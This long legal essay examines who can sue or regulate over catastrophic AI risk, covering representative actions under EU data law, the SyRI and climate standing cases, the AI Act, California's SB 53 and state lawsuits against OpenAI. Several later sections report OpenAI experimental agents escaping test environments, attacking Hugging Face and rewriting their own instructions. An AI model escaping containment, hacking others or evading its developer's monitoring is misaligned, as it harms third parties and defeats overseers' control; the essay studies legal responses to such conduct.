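The leading cases on Article 80 arose from a dispute over free games on Facebook. According to heise online's *BGH*, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) sued the company, now called Meta, in 2012, in its own name and without a request from any player. Facebook's App Center told users that by playing a game they allowed its maker to collect personal data and to post their scores and other information in their name. One game could also post their photos. vzbv argued that these notices did not meet the legal conditions for valid consent.

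The GDPR took effect while the case was under way, and Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, was unsure whether vzbv could still sue. Article 80(1) lets people authorise a non-profit to act for them. Article 80(2) lets member states allow such an organisation to sue without authorisation, if it considers that someone's rights have been infringed "as a result of the processing" of personal data.

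In *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited v Bundesverband der Verbraucherzentralen und Verbraucherverbände* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Germany could let the consumer federation vzbv sue without naming anyone affected or proving that anyone had suffered harm. Describing a category of affected people can be enough. The court reasoned that these suits help to prevent infringements, and could not do so if an association had to wait for a particular person's case.

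The Bundesgerichtshof then asked whether an association can also sue over a failure to inform people, since a company has to inform them before it processes their data. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Meta Platforms Ireland (Action représentative)* (2024) that it can. Consent given without proper information may be invalid, which would make the processing unlawful. But the court added that the processing cannot be purely hypothetical. In March 2025 the Bundesgerichtshof's *App-Zentrum III* (2025) confirmed vzbv's right to sue, about thirteen years after the case began.

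An association can therefore sue without a victim, but only over the use of somebody's personal data. It can challenge the training of a model on such data, but not most of what makes a model dangerous. In May 2025 the consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused an interim order a few days before the training was due to start, because it found provisionally that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts. Even a win would only have removed the posts from the training data, as an individual's objection does.

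### The AI Act on the consumer associations' list

The Representative Actions Directive covers breaches of dozens of EU laws listed in an annex, whether or not they involve personal data. Article 110 of the AI Act added that Act to the list. To sue in another member state, an organisation must be a non-profit, be independent of businesses and have spent at least 12 months publicly protecting consumers. Member states may set their own criteria for domestic cases. An organisation seeking an injunction does not have to prove that any consumer suffered a loss or that the company was at fault.

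The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. If a developer sold a model in Europe without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, an approved consumer association could argue that this breach "may harm" consumers and ask a court to order the tests. This is the closest EU law comes to letting a private body sue over a catastrophic risk.

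The developer would probably object that Article 88 gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, exclusive powers to enforce these duties. The association could answer that Article 110 adds the whole Act to the list, with no exception for the chapter on general-purpose models, and that Article 88 is meant to exclude national regulators, not courts. Both readings are plausible. If the developer's is right, associations can enforce the rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves as machines, but not the rules on models that could cause a disaster.

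A judge may also doubt that an epidemic is a consumer matter, since most of its victims might never have used the model. This objection seems weaker, because the directive's list already includes general product safety law, which is meant to stop products from killing people. Proving the breach would be harder. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, but only after the association has produced what it reasonably can, and an association knows little about which tests a company carried out. An association that loses also normally pays the other side's costs. The Act's research exemption would again exclude a model that a company never releases.

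No association appears to have sued over the duties for general-purpose models so far, but those duties began to apply only in August 2025, and Article 110 a year later.

### SyRI

Dutch law is broader, because Article 3:305a covers more than data and consumer claims. A foundation or association can sue to protect similar interests of other people, including interests that everybody shares, if its articles of association cover them. Since 2020 it has had to meet stricter rules on its funding, supervision and connection with the Netherlands, and it must first try to settle with the defendant. A judge can waive some of these rules for a public-interest claim, but the organisation then cannot ask for damages.

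The best-known use of the article against an automated system concerned SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which the Dutch government used to look for welfare and tax fraud. SyRI linked records from different public bodies on work, taxes, housing, benefits and much else, and flagged people as worth investigating. The Hague District Court remarked in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that it was hard to imagine any type of personal data that the system could not use. The government confirmed at the hearing that it had applied SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

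Five organisations and two individuals sued, and a trade union federation joined them. The court refused to hear the individuals, both authors and columnists with serious concerns about the system, because they had given no facts to suggest a concrete connection between SyRI and their own lives. The possibility that anyone's data could end up in a SyRI project was not enough. The two could hardly have offered much more, since the government did not notify people when it processed their data, and people it had flagged found out only if they asked.

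The court heard four of the five organisations. Three, which defend human rights or privacy, could sue because they promote the general interest. The fourth represented psychotherapists and their patients. The State objected that SyRI could not process medical data, but the judges did not think the organisation needed such a specific interest. The court did not hear the fifth, a council that advises on welfare policy, because it had no legal personality.

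On the merits, the court found a breach of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so the judges could not check whether the intrusion was proportionate, or whether the system linked people to fraud because they were poor or had an immigrant background. The secrecy counted against the government because a state must justify any interference with private life. A company sued for ordinary negligence usually has no such burden, so an AI developer's secrecy would be more likely to hurt the claimant.

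The court declared that the rules on SyRI had no binding effect on the four organisations or on the people they represented. One of the four, Privacy First, represents all citizens of the Netherlands, so the ruling left the government little scope to use the system. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal. The court refused to make the government disclose the risk models used in two projects. It also refused to order the government to destroy all the data it had collected, partly because that request depended too much on individual circumstances.

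### How the climate claimants got into court

SyRI was already processing real people's records when the organisations sued. Climate cases are a better test of whether associations can sue over harm that is widespread and mostly in the future.

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepts them only from victims and does not allow an *actio popularis*, a suit on behalf of the public. Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, and four of its members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The four members were over 80, and their health suffered in heatwaves. A Swiss court had rejected the case of the association and the four women on the ground that climate change affects other groups besides women over 75.

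The European Court of Human Rights' *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024) summarises the ruling. An individual who complains about climate change must show both a high intensity of exposure to its effects and a pressing need for individual protection. The Court called this threshold "especially high", and none of the four women met it. The association did not have to meet it. ESCR-Net's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* lists the conditions that apply to an association instead:

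- It is lawfully established in the country concerned or has standing to act there.
- Its statutes give it a dedicated purpose that covers the threat from climate change.
- It is genuinely qualified to act for the people affected, and representative of them.

The people an association represents do not have to qualify as victims themselves. The association could therefore bring a complaint that the four women could not bring as individuals. By sixteen votes to one, the Court held that Switzerland had violated Article 8, because it had set no carbon budget or equivalent limit and had missed its earlier targets.

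Switzerland had argued that its emissions were too small a part of the problem. The European Court of Human Rights answered that a state cannot escape responsibility by pointing to other states. A claimant need only show that reasonable measures had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, not that the harm would not have happened "but for" the state's failure. This test would have helped Tamlyn Hunt, whose case in Hawaii failed partly because OpenAI's competitors would have carried on.

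The Court left Switzerland to choose its own measures, under the supervision of a committee of European governments. It awarded the association €80,000 for costs. Two months later, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

In *Urgenda*, a court in The Hague ordered the Netherlands in 2015 to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 per cent below the 1990 level by the end of 2020, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019. The Urgenda foundation had sued under Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code together with 886 individuals. The first court held that the individuals lacked a sufficient interest of their own in addition to the foundation's. The Supreme Court based the State's duty on the rights to life and private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It also held that the Convention's victim requirement, which governs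 access to the court in Strasbourg, did not stop Urgenda from relying on those rights in Dutch courts.

The EU's own courts have been much less open to such claims. In *Carvalho*, families from several EU countries, Kenya and Fiji, and a Swedish association of young Sámi, argued that the EU's 2018 climate laws were too weak. Someone who challenges EU legislation directly must normally be "individually concerned". Since the *Plaumann* case of 1963, this has meant that the legislation affects her because of something that sets her apart from everyone else. ClientEarth's *The General Court rejects the People Climate Case as inadmissible* reports the lower court's reasoning that climate change is likely to affect every individual in one way or another, so the families were not individually concerned. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice confirms that the action brought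 by families* (2021) announced that their appeal failed.

On this reasoning, the more people a law endangers, the fewer can challenge it. *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* considers whether the Strasbourg ruling should lead the EU courts to change their test. The EU courts may feel less need to do so than Strasbourg did, because a claimant can also start in a national court and ask it to refer a question about the validity of an EU law to Luxembourg. But an AI catastrophe, like climate change, would affect everyone, so anyone who thought that the Digital Omnibus had weakened the AI Act too much would have no direct way to challenge the Omnibus.

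### Which of these advantages AI claimants have

The climate claimants did not have to prove that climate change was dangerous. Neither Switzerland nor the governments that supported it disputed the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so the European Court of Human Rights took the danger as a fact. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts write with the backing of some 30 countries. The report records agreement that models increasingly have dangerous abilities, but wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI. An association would therefore have a stronger case if it complained about AI agents breaking into computers, which they did repeatedly in 2026, than if it complained about extinction.

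Scientists can also measure emissions and work out how much the world may still emit, so a court can check whether a country has set itself a share of that total. AI risk has no comparable unit of measurement, which was Weil's objection to taxing risky models. Most European countries also have no frontier developer, so they have no share of the risk to cut. They could still restrict what foreign companies sell on their markets, protect hospitals and power grids from hacking, and prepare for epidemics. A complaint that a country had failed to take such precautions would fit the Strasbourg test quite well, since the test is only whether reasonable measures could have reduced the harm.

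The third advantage was that states had made promises. Switzerland had joined the Paris Agreement and then missed one of its own targets, and the Netherlands had at first planned to cut emissions by 30 per cent by 2020. On AI, 28 countries and the EU agreed in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic" harm, but they promised little beyond cooperation. The AI Act does give EU member states definite duties, such as appointing national authorities, and an association could show that a government had missed a deadline. However, those authorities do not supervise general-purpose models, so the delay would have little to do with catastrophic risk.

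Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI even though they have not promised to. They accept that nobody knows the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but say that experts generally agree it is not zero. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action when delay may cause irreversible harm. They regard this as a general principle of international law and argue that, combined with the right to life, it would oblige states to regulate the risk.

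Under Druzin and colleagues' argument, an AI claimant would not need agreed science, which is what such claimants most lack. But its main premise, the precautionary principle, is contested. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the principle requires, and many states do not accept that it binds them in general. The principle can also be used to argue against a strict rule, which might delay medicines that would save lives. Their survey evidence is also fairly weak. They cite a poll in which over a third of researchers thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, but this does not show how likely they thought it was.

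A recent judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), supports them in part. The case concerned decades of illegal dumping and burning of toxic waste near Naples. The Court held that Italy had violated the right to life. Italy had to protect residents from a serious and real danger, even without scientific proof of exactly how the pollution had affected any one of them. The support is only partial because the waste was already in the ground and its dangers were well known.

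In the same judgment, the Court refused to hear several associations that had joined the case, because it saw no reason to extend the special rule from *KlimaSeniorinnen* to local pollution. It had justified that rule by calling climate change a common concern of humankind whose burden has to be shared between generations. An association could argue, with some justification, that the same is true of AI catastrophe, but it would be asking for a second exception soon after the Court refused to make one for local pollution.

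Without that exception, individuals would have to qualify as victims, and an older case suggests that they would fail. In *E.W. v. the Netherlands* (1993), 6,588 people complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that plans to station American nuclear missiles in the country threatened their right to life. The Committee rejected the complaint because the preparations had neither violated that right nor created an imminent prospect of a violation. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right that states have a duty to act, that duty may be unenforceable in an international forum before the disaster.

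### Suing a government or suing a company

Human rights treaties bind states, so an association cannot sue OpenAI in the European Court of Human Rights. It cannot sue the United States there either, because the United States is not a party to the Convention. On the same day as *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court rejected a climate case by six young Portuguese people against 32 countries other than their own, because those countries had no jurisdiction over them. A French association worried about AI could therefore bring a complaint against France, but only after going through the French courts.

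A suit against a government can at best produce better rules, which the government then has to write and enforce. A suit against a company could change its conduct directly, but the claimant must rely on a legal duty that applies to companies. The AI Act and the GDPR contain such duties. Dutch law also has a general duty of care, which the environmental group Milieudefensie used together with Article 3:305a against Shell. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, and that human rights help to define that duty, but it found no scientific consensus on what percentage an individual company should achieve. Milieudefensie took the case to the Supreme Court.

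An association suing an AI developer in the Netherlands would face the same difficulty in a worse form, because no one can state the acceptable level of catastrophic risk even for the whole world. As in California, it would do better to ask for a particular precaution than for a general limit, and it could cite the developer's own safety policy as evidence of what a careful company does. A Dutch court can hear a claim against a foreign company over harm that may occur in the Netherlands, and can attach a penalty payment to its order. Such penalties could change how a company tests models in California, depending on their size and on how much business the company does in the Netherlands.

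## Enforcement by regulators and attorneys general

Regulators and attorneys general already have the authority to act for other people because their job is to protect the public, whereas an association that wants to sue over AI has to find a law that lets it do so. When attorneys general enforce consumer or nuisance law in their own states' courts, they generally don't have to identify a victim or show a loss of their own. How much they can do about a catastrophic risk depends largely on what they can find out and how early the law lets them act.

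### When regulation works better than liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell asked when society should control a danger by making people pay for the harm they cause and when it should set rules in advance. He compared the two approaches on knowledge, ability to pay, the chance of escaping a lawsuit, and administrative cost.

Liability works better than regulation where companies know more than a regulator about the risk and the cost of precautions, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. AI developers have the models, the test results and most of the experts. But even they cannot reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do, so their advantage is smaller than it looks. A regulator that receives reports from every developer may also notice a pattern that no single developer would see.

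Regulation works better than private lawsuits where a company could not pay for the harm or might never face a claim. Suppose an accident would cost $1 trillion and the developer could pay $100 billion. If victims have only a 50 per cent chance of tracing the accident to that developer, its expected payment is $50 billion, or 5 per cent of the loss. After an engineered epidemic the chance could be much lower, because investigators might never learn which model had helped the culprit.

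Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts spend money only when something has gone wrong, while inspectors must be paid every year. But very few companies train frontier models, so inspecting them all would cost little compared with the possible loss. If there is a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $10 trillion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. A regulator with an annual budget of $100 million would pay for itself by removing a tenth of that risk.

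On these tests, catastrophic AI risk looks like a case for regulation, with the serious reservation that regulators may know too little about it. Shavell thought societies should often combine regulation with liability. The first American laws on frontier AI are meant to inform regulators before anyone decides what companies must do.

### State laws that make developers disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and a report when they release a new model. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to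 more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model that evades its developer's control.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. Most of the AI Act does not cover such models.

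*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 is a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check. The checking is the weaker part of this approach, because the law requires no independent audit and gives no agency a right to test a model before release.

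New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach but has not yet taken effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text closer to California's. Ziosi and colleagues note that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

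The EU's rules for general-purpose models go further than either of the two older state laws:

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Who enforces | Attorney General, in court | Attorney General, in court; a new state office supervises | European Commission, through the AI Office |
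| What triggers a penalty | Missing or false disclosures, unreported incidents, breach of the developer's own framework | Mainly missing reports and false statements | Breach of the Act, or refusing information, access or an ordered measure |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
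| Express power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes, from the EU market |

For a developer with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum penalty would be $900 million in the EU and less than the cost of a short product delay in California. The California penalty may still matter, because a public finding that a company ignored its own safety framework would help other plaintiffs and worry investors.

SB 53 also has a gap for near misses. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody. The attack might fall under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic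 risk. That category excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI could say that its models were being tested. California could answer that the test was designed to measure the models' hacking skills, not to elicit an escape.

Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Stricter enforcement of the current law would not be enough to do either.

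### What the AI Office can order

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of the most capable models. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can start by asking a developer for documents and information, and can fine it for incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the developer's programming interface, and to source code. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a model that poses a concrete risk in the EU, so an investigation can begin without a complaint.

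The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Nobody has to have been injured, and the wording does not require the harm to be imminent. Of the laws in force, this one comes closest to providing a power designed for catastrophic risk, though the Commission can only keep a model off the European market and cannot stop a company from training one in California.

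The Commission has not yet fined a developer under these rules. The AI Office has asked for information about the incidents of 2026, but lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the Act covers them. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, so the Act's research exemption may apply.

However, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, and treat later versions that the same developer builds from it as the same model. If OpenAI built the experimental version from a model already on sale in Europe, the duty to manage that model's risks may have continued during the tests. A model trained from scratch would be easier to exempt, but outsiders do not know how OpenAI built this one.

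Even if the Act applies, a developer only has to report "serious" incidents. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so the leak of images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users might fit the definition more easily than a two-day attack by hundreds of agents, although the attack is far better evidence of catastrophic risk.

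### How consumer law came to cover catastrophes

American attorneys general are using consumer protection statutes against AI companies rather than waiting for laws on frontier AI. Every state has a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices, and EPIC, a privacy research group, argues in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that no law has an exemption for AI. These statutes are useful here because the violation can be a company's claim that its product is safe. The state has to prove that the claim was misleading, which it can do before the product has killed anyone.

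Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses the company and Sam Altman of deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, selling a defective product and creating a public nuisance. It mainly concerns suicides, mass shootings, addicted teenagers and the collection of children's data. The state raises catastrophic risk in an argument about defective design, alleging that the defendants released ChatGPT despite knowing of dangers that, by their own account, included human extinction. None of the specific orders Florida requested in June would have restricted the training of new models.

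OpenAI moved the case to federal court. According to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026), the company argued that the complaint raised federal questions because it cited the federal law on children's online privacy. Florida had anticipated this argument and expressly disclaimed any federal claim. The judge returned the case to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). The process took at least two months. Still, an attorney general who pleads carefully can evidently keep a case in state court.

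OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face and several other targets when Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction on 28 September. Besides protections for children, he wanted the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The other orders he requested would keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop it from prolonging conversations and restrict its use of the first person (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

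Uthmeier's lawyers also argued that OpenAI had publicly endorsed such limits, and so had asked the government to "tie them to the mast". This argument is stronger as rhetoric than as law, because supporting an industry-wide slowdown does not mean consenting to an order against one company. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, quote OpenAI's reply that it wants policies covering every developer.

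OpenAI's training pause began on 20 September, eight days before Uthmeier filed the motion, so the motion did not cause it. Walker and Lotz report that OpenAI had already announced the pause when he filed. The company had a more immediate reason to pause than the lawsuit, since its agents had again escaped a test environment. The lawsuit predated the pause, however, so one could argue that OpenAI paused partly to improve its position in court.

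On 14 October eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. As in Florida, most of the allegations concern the chatbot's effects on users, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. The states also accuse OpenAI of creating agents that hacked other companies and wrote themselves new instructions. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) quotes Idaho's claim that the public now faces "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children, and that its review of misbehaving models had found nothing close to the July attack.

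California's suit of 16 November instead focuses on the attack itself, which the state's Attorney General says lasted about two and a half days and was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that the company missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) likewise describes a combination of deceptive safety claims and danger to the public.

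The front page of California's complaint does not cite SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 sets penalties for poor disclosure but does not expressly let a judge order a company to change how it tests its models. The Unfair Competition Law, which the state used instead, allows such orders.

No court has yet ordered OpenAI to stop developing a model in any of these cases. The multi-state campaign against Meta suggests that long enforcement efforts can succeed. Fortune reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children, and to new safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. However, those states could point to children whom the platforms had already hurt.

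Consumer statutes often set penalties by counting violations. Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. It alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in the state are under 13, and if a court counted 20,000 of them as one violation each, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson that was based on the number of misleading communications about its pelvic implants. A court has no obvious way to count violations when the alleged wrong is a single decision to test a dangerous model that exposes everyone to a small risk. It could count the company's false assurances about the test, but the penalty would then depend on how often the company advertised its safety.

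A company could make itself harder to accuse of deception by saying less about its safety practices, which general consumer law doesn't usually require it to describe. SB 53 limits this option by requiring large developers to publish a framework and prohibiting them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An attorney general can then compare the framework with what the company did.

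The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national law against unfair and deceptive practices, can demand information without suspecting a violation. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children. In 2023 it had demanded information from OpenAI about false statements and data security. The FTC could use the same power to ask about escaped agents or stolen models, but the 2025 orders concerned the psychological effects of chatbots.

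### Charities, another interest without an owner

Attorneys general have long enforced one interest that belongs to nobody in particular, the proper use of charitable gifts. When someone gives money to a charity for the poor or for cancer research, the people who might benefit are too numerous and uncertain to sue, and the donor has given the money away. The law therefore lets the attorney general act for the public if the charity's managers misuse its assets.

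OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to benefit humanity. When it restructured in October 2025, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. They let the business become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, but only on conditions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business's board. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A Foundation safety committee can stop the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

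The conditions that the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI are more than most of the lawsuits are likely to achieve. They did not have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, because OpenAI wanted their agreement to its restructuring and they could have gone to court to block it. They had that bargaining power only while the restructuring was pending, and enforcing the conditions now is harder. The committee's members have to recognise a danger and use their power. An attorney general who disagrees with their judgment would have to show that they neglected the mission, not merely that they took a risk he would have avoided.

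Elon Musk tried to enforce the same purpose privately. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and he argued that the company and its leaders had betrayed the charitable mission his gifts were meant to support. Donors usually cannot bring such a claim, but the judge let his go to trial on the theory that his gifts had created a charitable trust. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, so the trial ended without a decision on whether OpenAI had broken its promise to the public.

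Public enforcement has a clear advantage when it comes to time limits. California's Attorney General has ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, considerably longer than Musk had. A time limit that starts when one donor should have noticed a problem makes sense if the claim protects that donor, but not if it protects everybody.

This enforcement model works only because OpenAI started as a charity, which Google never was. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to make such a company balance profit against its public purpose, and they have an obvious reason not to. Members of the public who fear the company's AI models cannot sue to enforce that duty.

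### Staff, politics and dependence on the companies

An attorney general's office handles cases ranging from fraud to water pollution, and few of its lawyers have worked with frontier models. Florida's complaint lists three lawyers from Keller Postman, a private firm that specialises in mass claims. California's lists eight state lawyers besides Attorney General Rob Bonta. They face a company that Florida values at more than $850 billion. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, and its work includes promoting AI as well as supervising it.

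Public bodies also compete with AI companies for staff. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another of its writers moved into government, joining California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports under SB 53.

Most state attorneys general are elected, and many go on to run for governor. This gives them a reason to pursue companies that voters distrust, but also to put children's safety ahead of a danger that voters find remote. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general had joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. Bonta, a Democrat, is also suing OpenAI, so concern about the company is not confined to one party. The greater political danger may come at settlement. An attorney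 general who wins parental controls and a large payment can announce a victory, and may be willing to drop a demand for guardrails on new models to get it.

The FTC is more exposed to national politics. President Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. That December, the agency cancelled a year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the administration told it to review past orders that might burden AI innovation.

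Even a well-staffed regulator depends heavily on what companies tell it, and a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. If California's account of the July attack is correct, Hugging Face discovered it before OpenAI did, and a duty to report incidents within 15 days of discovery would have had no effect until then. The larger problem was inadequate monitoring. If companies reported all of the tens of thousands of episodes now under investigation, a regulator would need a way to find the few that mattered. It would have to trust the companies' selection if they reported only the episodes they thought serious.

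Federal law could also remove some of the states' powers. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither the order nor the task force can cancel a state law, but Congress can. If Congress overrode only laws written for AI, SB 53 would no longer apply, but the consumer and nuisance suits could continue. Attorneys general could then still punish false safety claims, but they would lose much of the information that shows whether a claim is false.

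### The return of the imminence problem

The main draft before the US Senate would let the government block dangerous models, which no American agency can do now. In October 2026, Politico published a narrower draft that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by proving in court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

Letting an agency block a model differs from requiring the government to sue partly in who bears the burden of delay. If the agency can block the model first and the developer has to challenge the decision, the model stays unreleased during the challenge. If the government has to win in court first, the developer can release the model in the meantime unless the judge grants an interim order. If anyone can download the model's weights during those few months, the later judgment would be almost useless.

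There is a serious argument for Anthropic's approach, which is that officials who can block models could use that power against companies they dislike. Early in 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift restrictions on military uses of its models. Judge Lin, who is also hearing *Mobley*, found that this was probably unlawful retaliation. But a court could protect developers from such abuse by reviewing an agency's decision promptly after it is made, without having to approve it first. Even if a judge's approval is required, that does not explain why the risk must also be imminent.

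A model that would help a competent biologist make a dangerous virus has that ability on the day of release, but an attack might come two years later or never. Whether the risk is imminent depends on whether the word refers to the attack or to the exposure. The federal law on hazardous waste allows suits where waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment". In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court explained that the threat must exist now, although people may not feel its effects until later. A bill that used this wording could cover this model. A bill that required only "imminent catastrophic risk" could lead a judge to ask when the catastrophe will happen, and the plaintiffs in *Clapper* lost on that question.

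The FTC faced this problem in a data security case against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had left a file with the details of 9,300 patients exposed on a file-sharing network. Nobody could show that a criminal had used the file. Federal law treats a practice as unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, and the FTC decided in 2016 that a low probability was enough if the possible injury was large. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the FTC's order while LabMD appealed. The court did not think that "likely" could reasonably include something with a low likelihood. Under that reading, the FTC could not act against a practice with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, though it could act against one that would probably cause a small loss.

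The Eleventh Circuit decided *LabMD v. FTC* (2018) on another ground, holding that the FTC's order was too vague for a court to enforce because it told the company to adopt a reasonable security programme without saying what that meant. Uthmeier's demand for independent safety guardrails has a similar weakness. His lawyers would do better to specify who must test a model, for which abilities, and what result would prevent its release.

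State courts are more generous to governments that ask for an injunction. Florida courts have presumed irreparable harm when a public body uses its power to protect health and safety. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over a hazardous waste site, the California Supreme Court held that if a government will probably win its case, courts should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The county was enforcing an ordinance that expressly allowed injunctions. Appeal courts have since applied the rule to cases under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

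The presumption disappears if the defendant shows that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. An AI company could easily show this if the order stopped it from training new models while its competitors continued. The judge would then have to compare the actual harms on each side, and Bonta's lawyers would have to say how likely a disaster is. If Bonta asked only for secure test environments, the company would struggle to show such harm, so the presumption would remain and the likelihood of a disaster would matter much less.

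Legislators can avoid much of the difficulty by using a verb such as "endanger", which covers risk as well as proven harm. In the 1970s the Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the agency restricted lead in petrol although scientists still disagreed about how much harm it did. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit upheld the rules by five votes to four. The majority held that danger means a risk of harm, not certain harm, and that a smaller probability can justify action when the possible harm is greater. Applied to AI, that reasoning would let a regulator act on a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, as the EU's "serious and substantiated concern" standard probably would.

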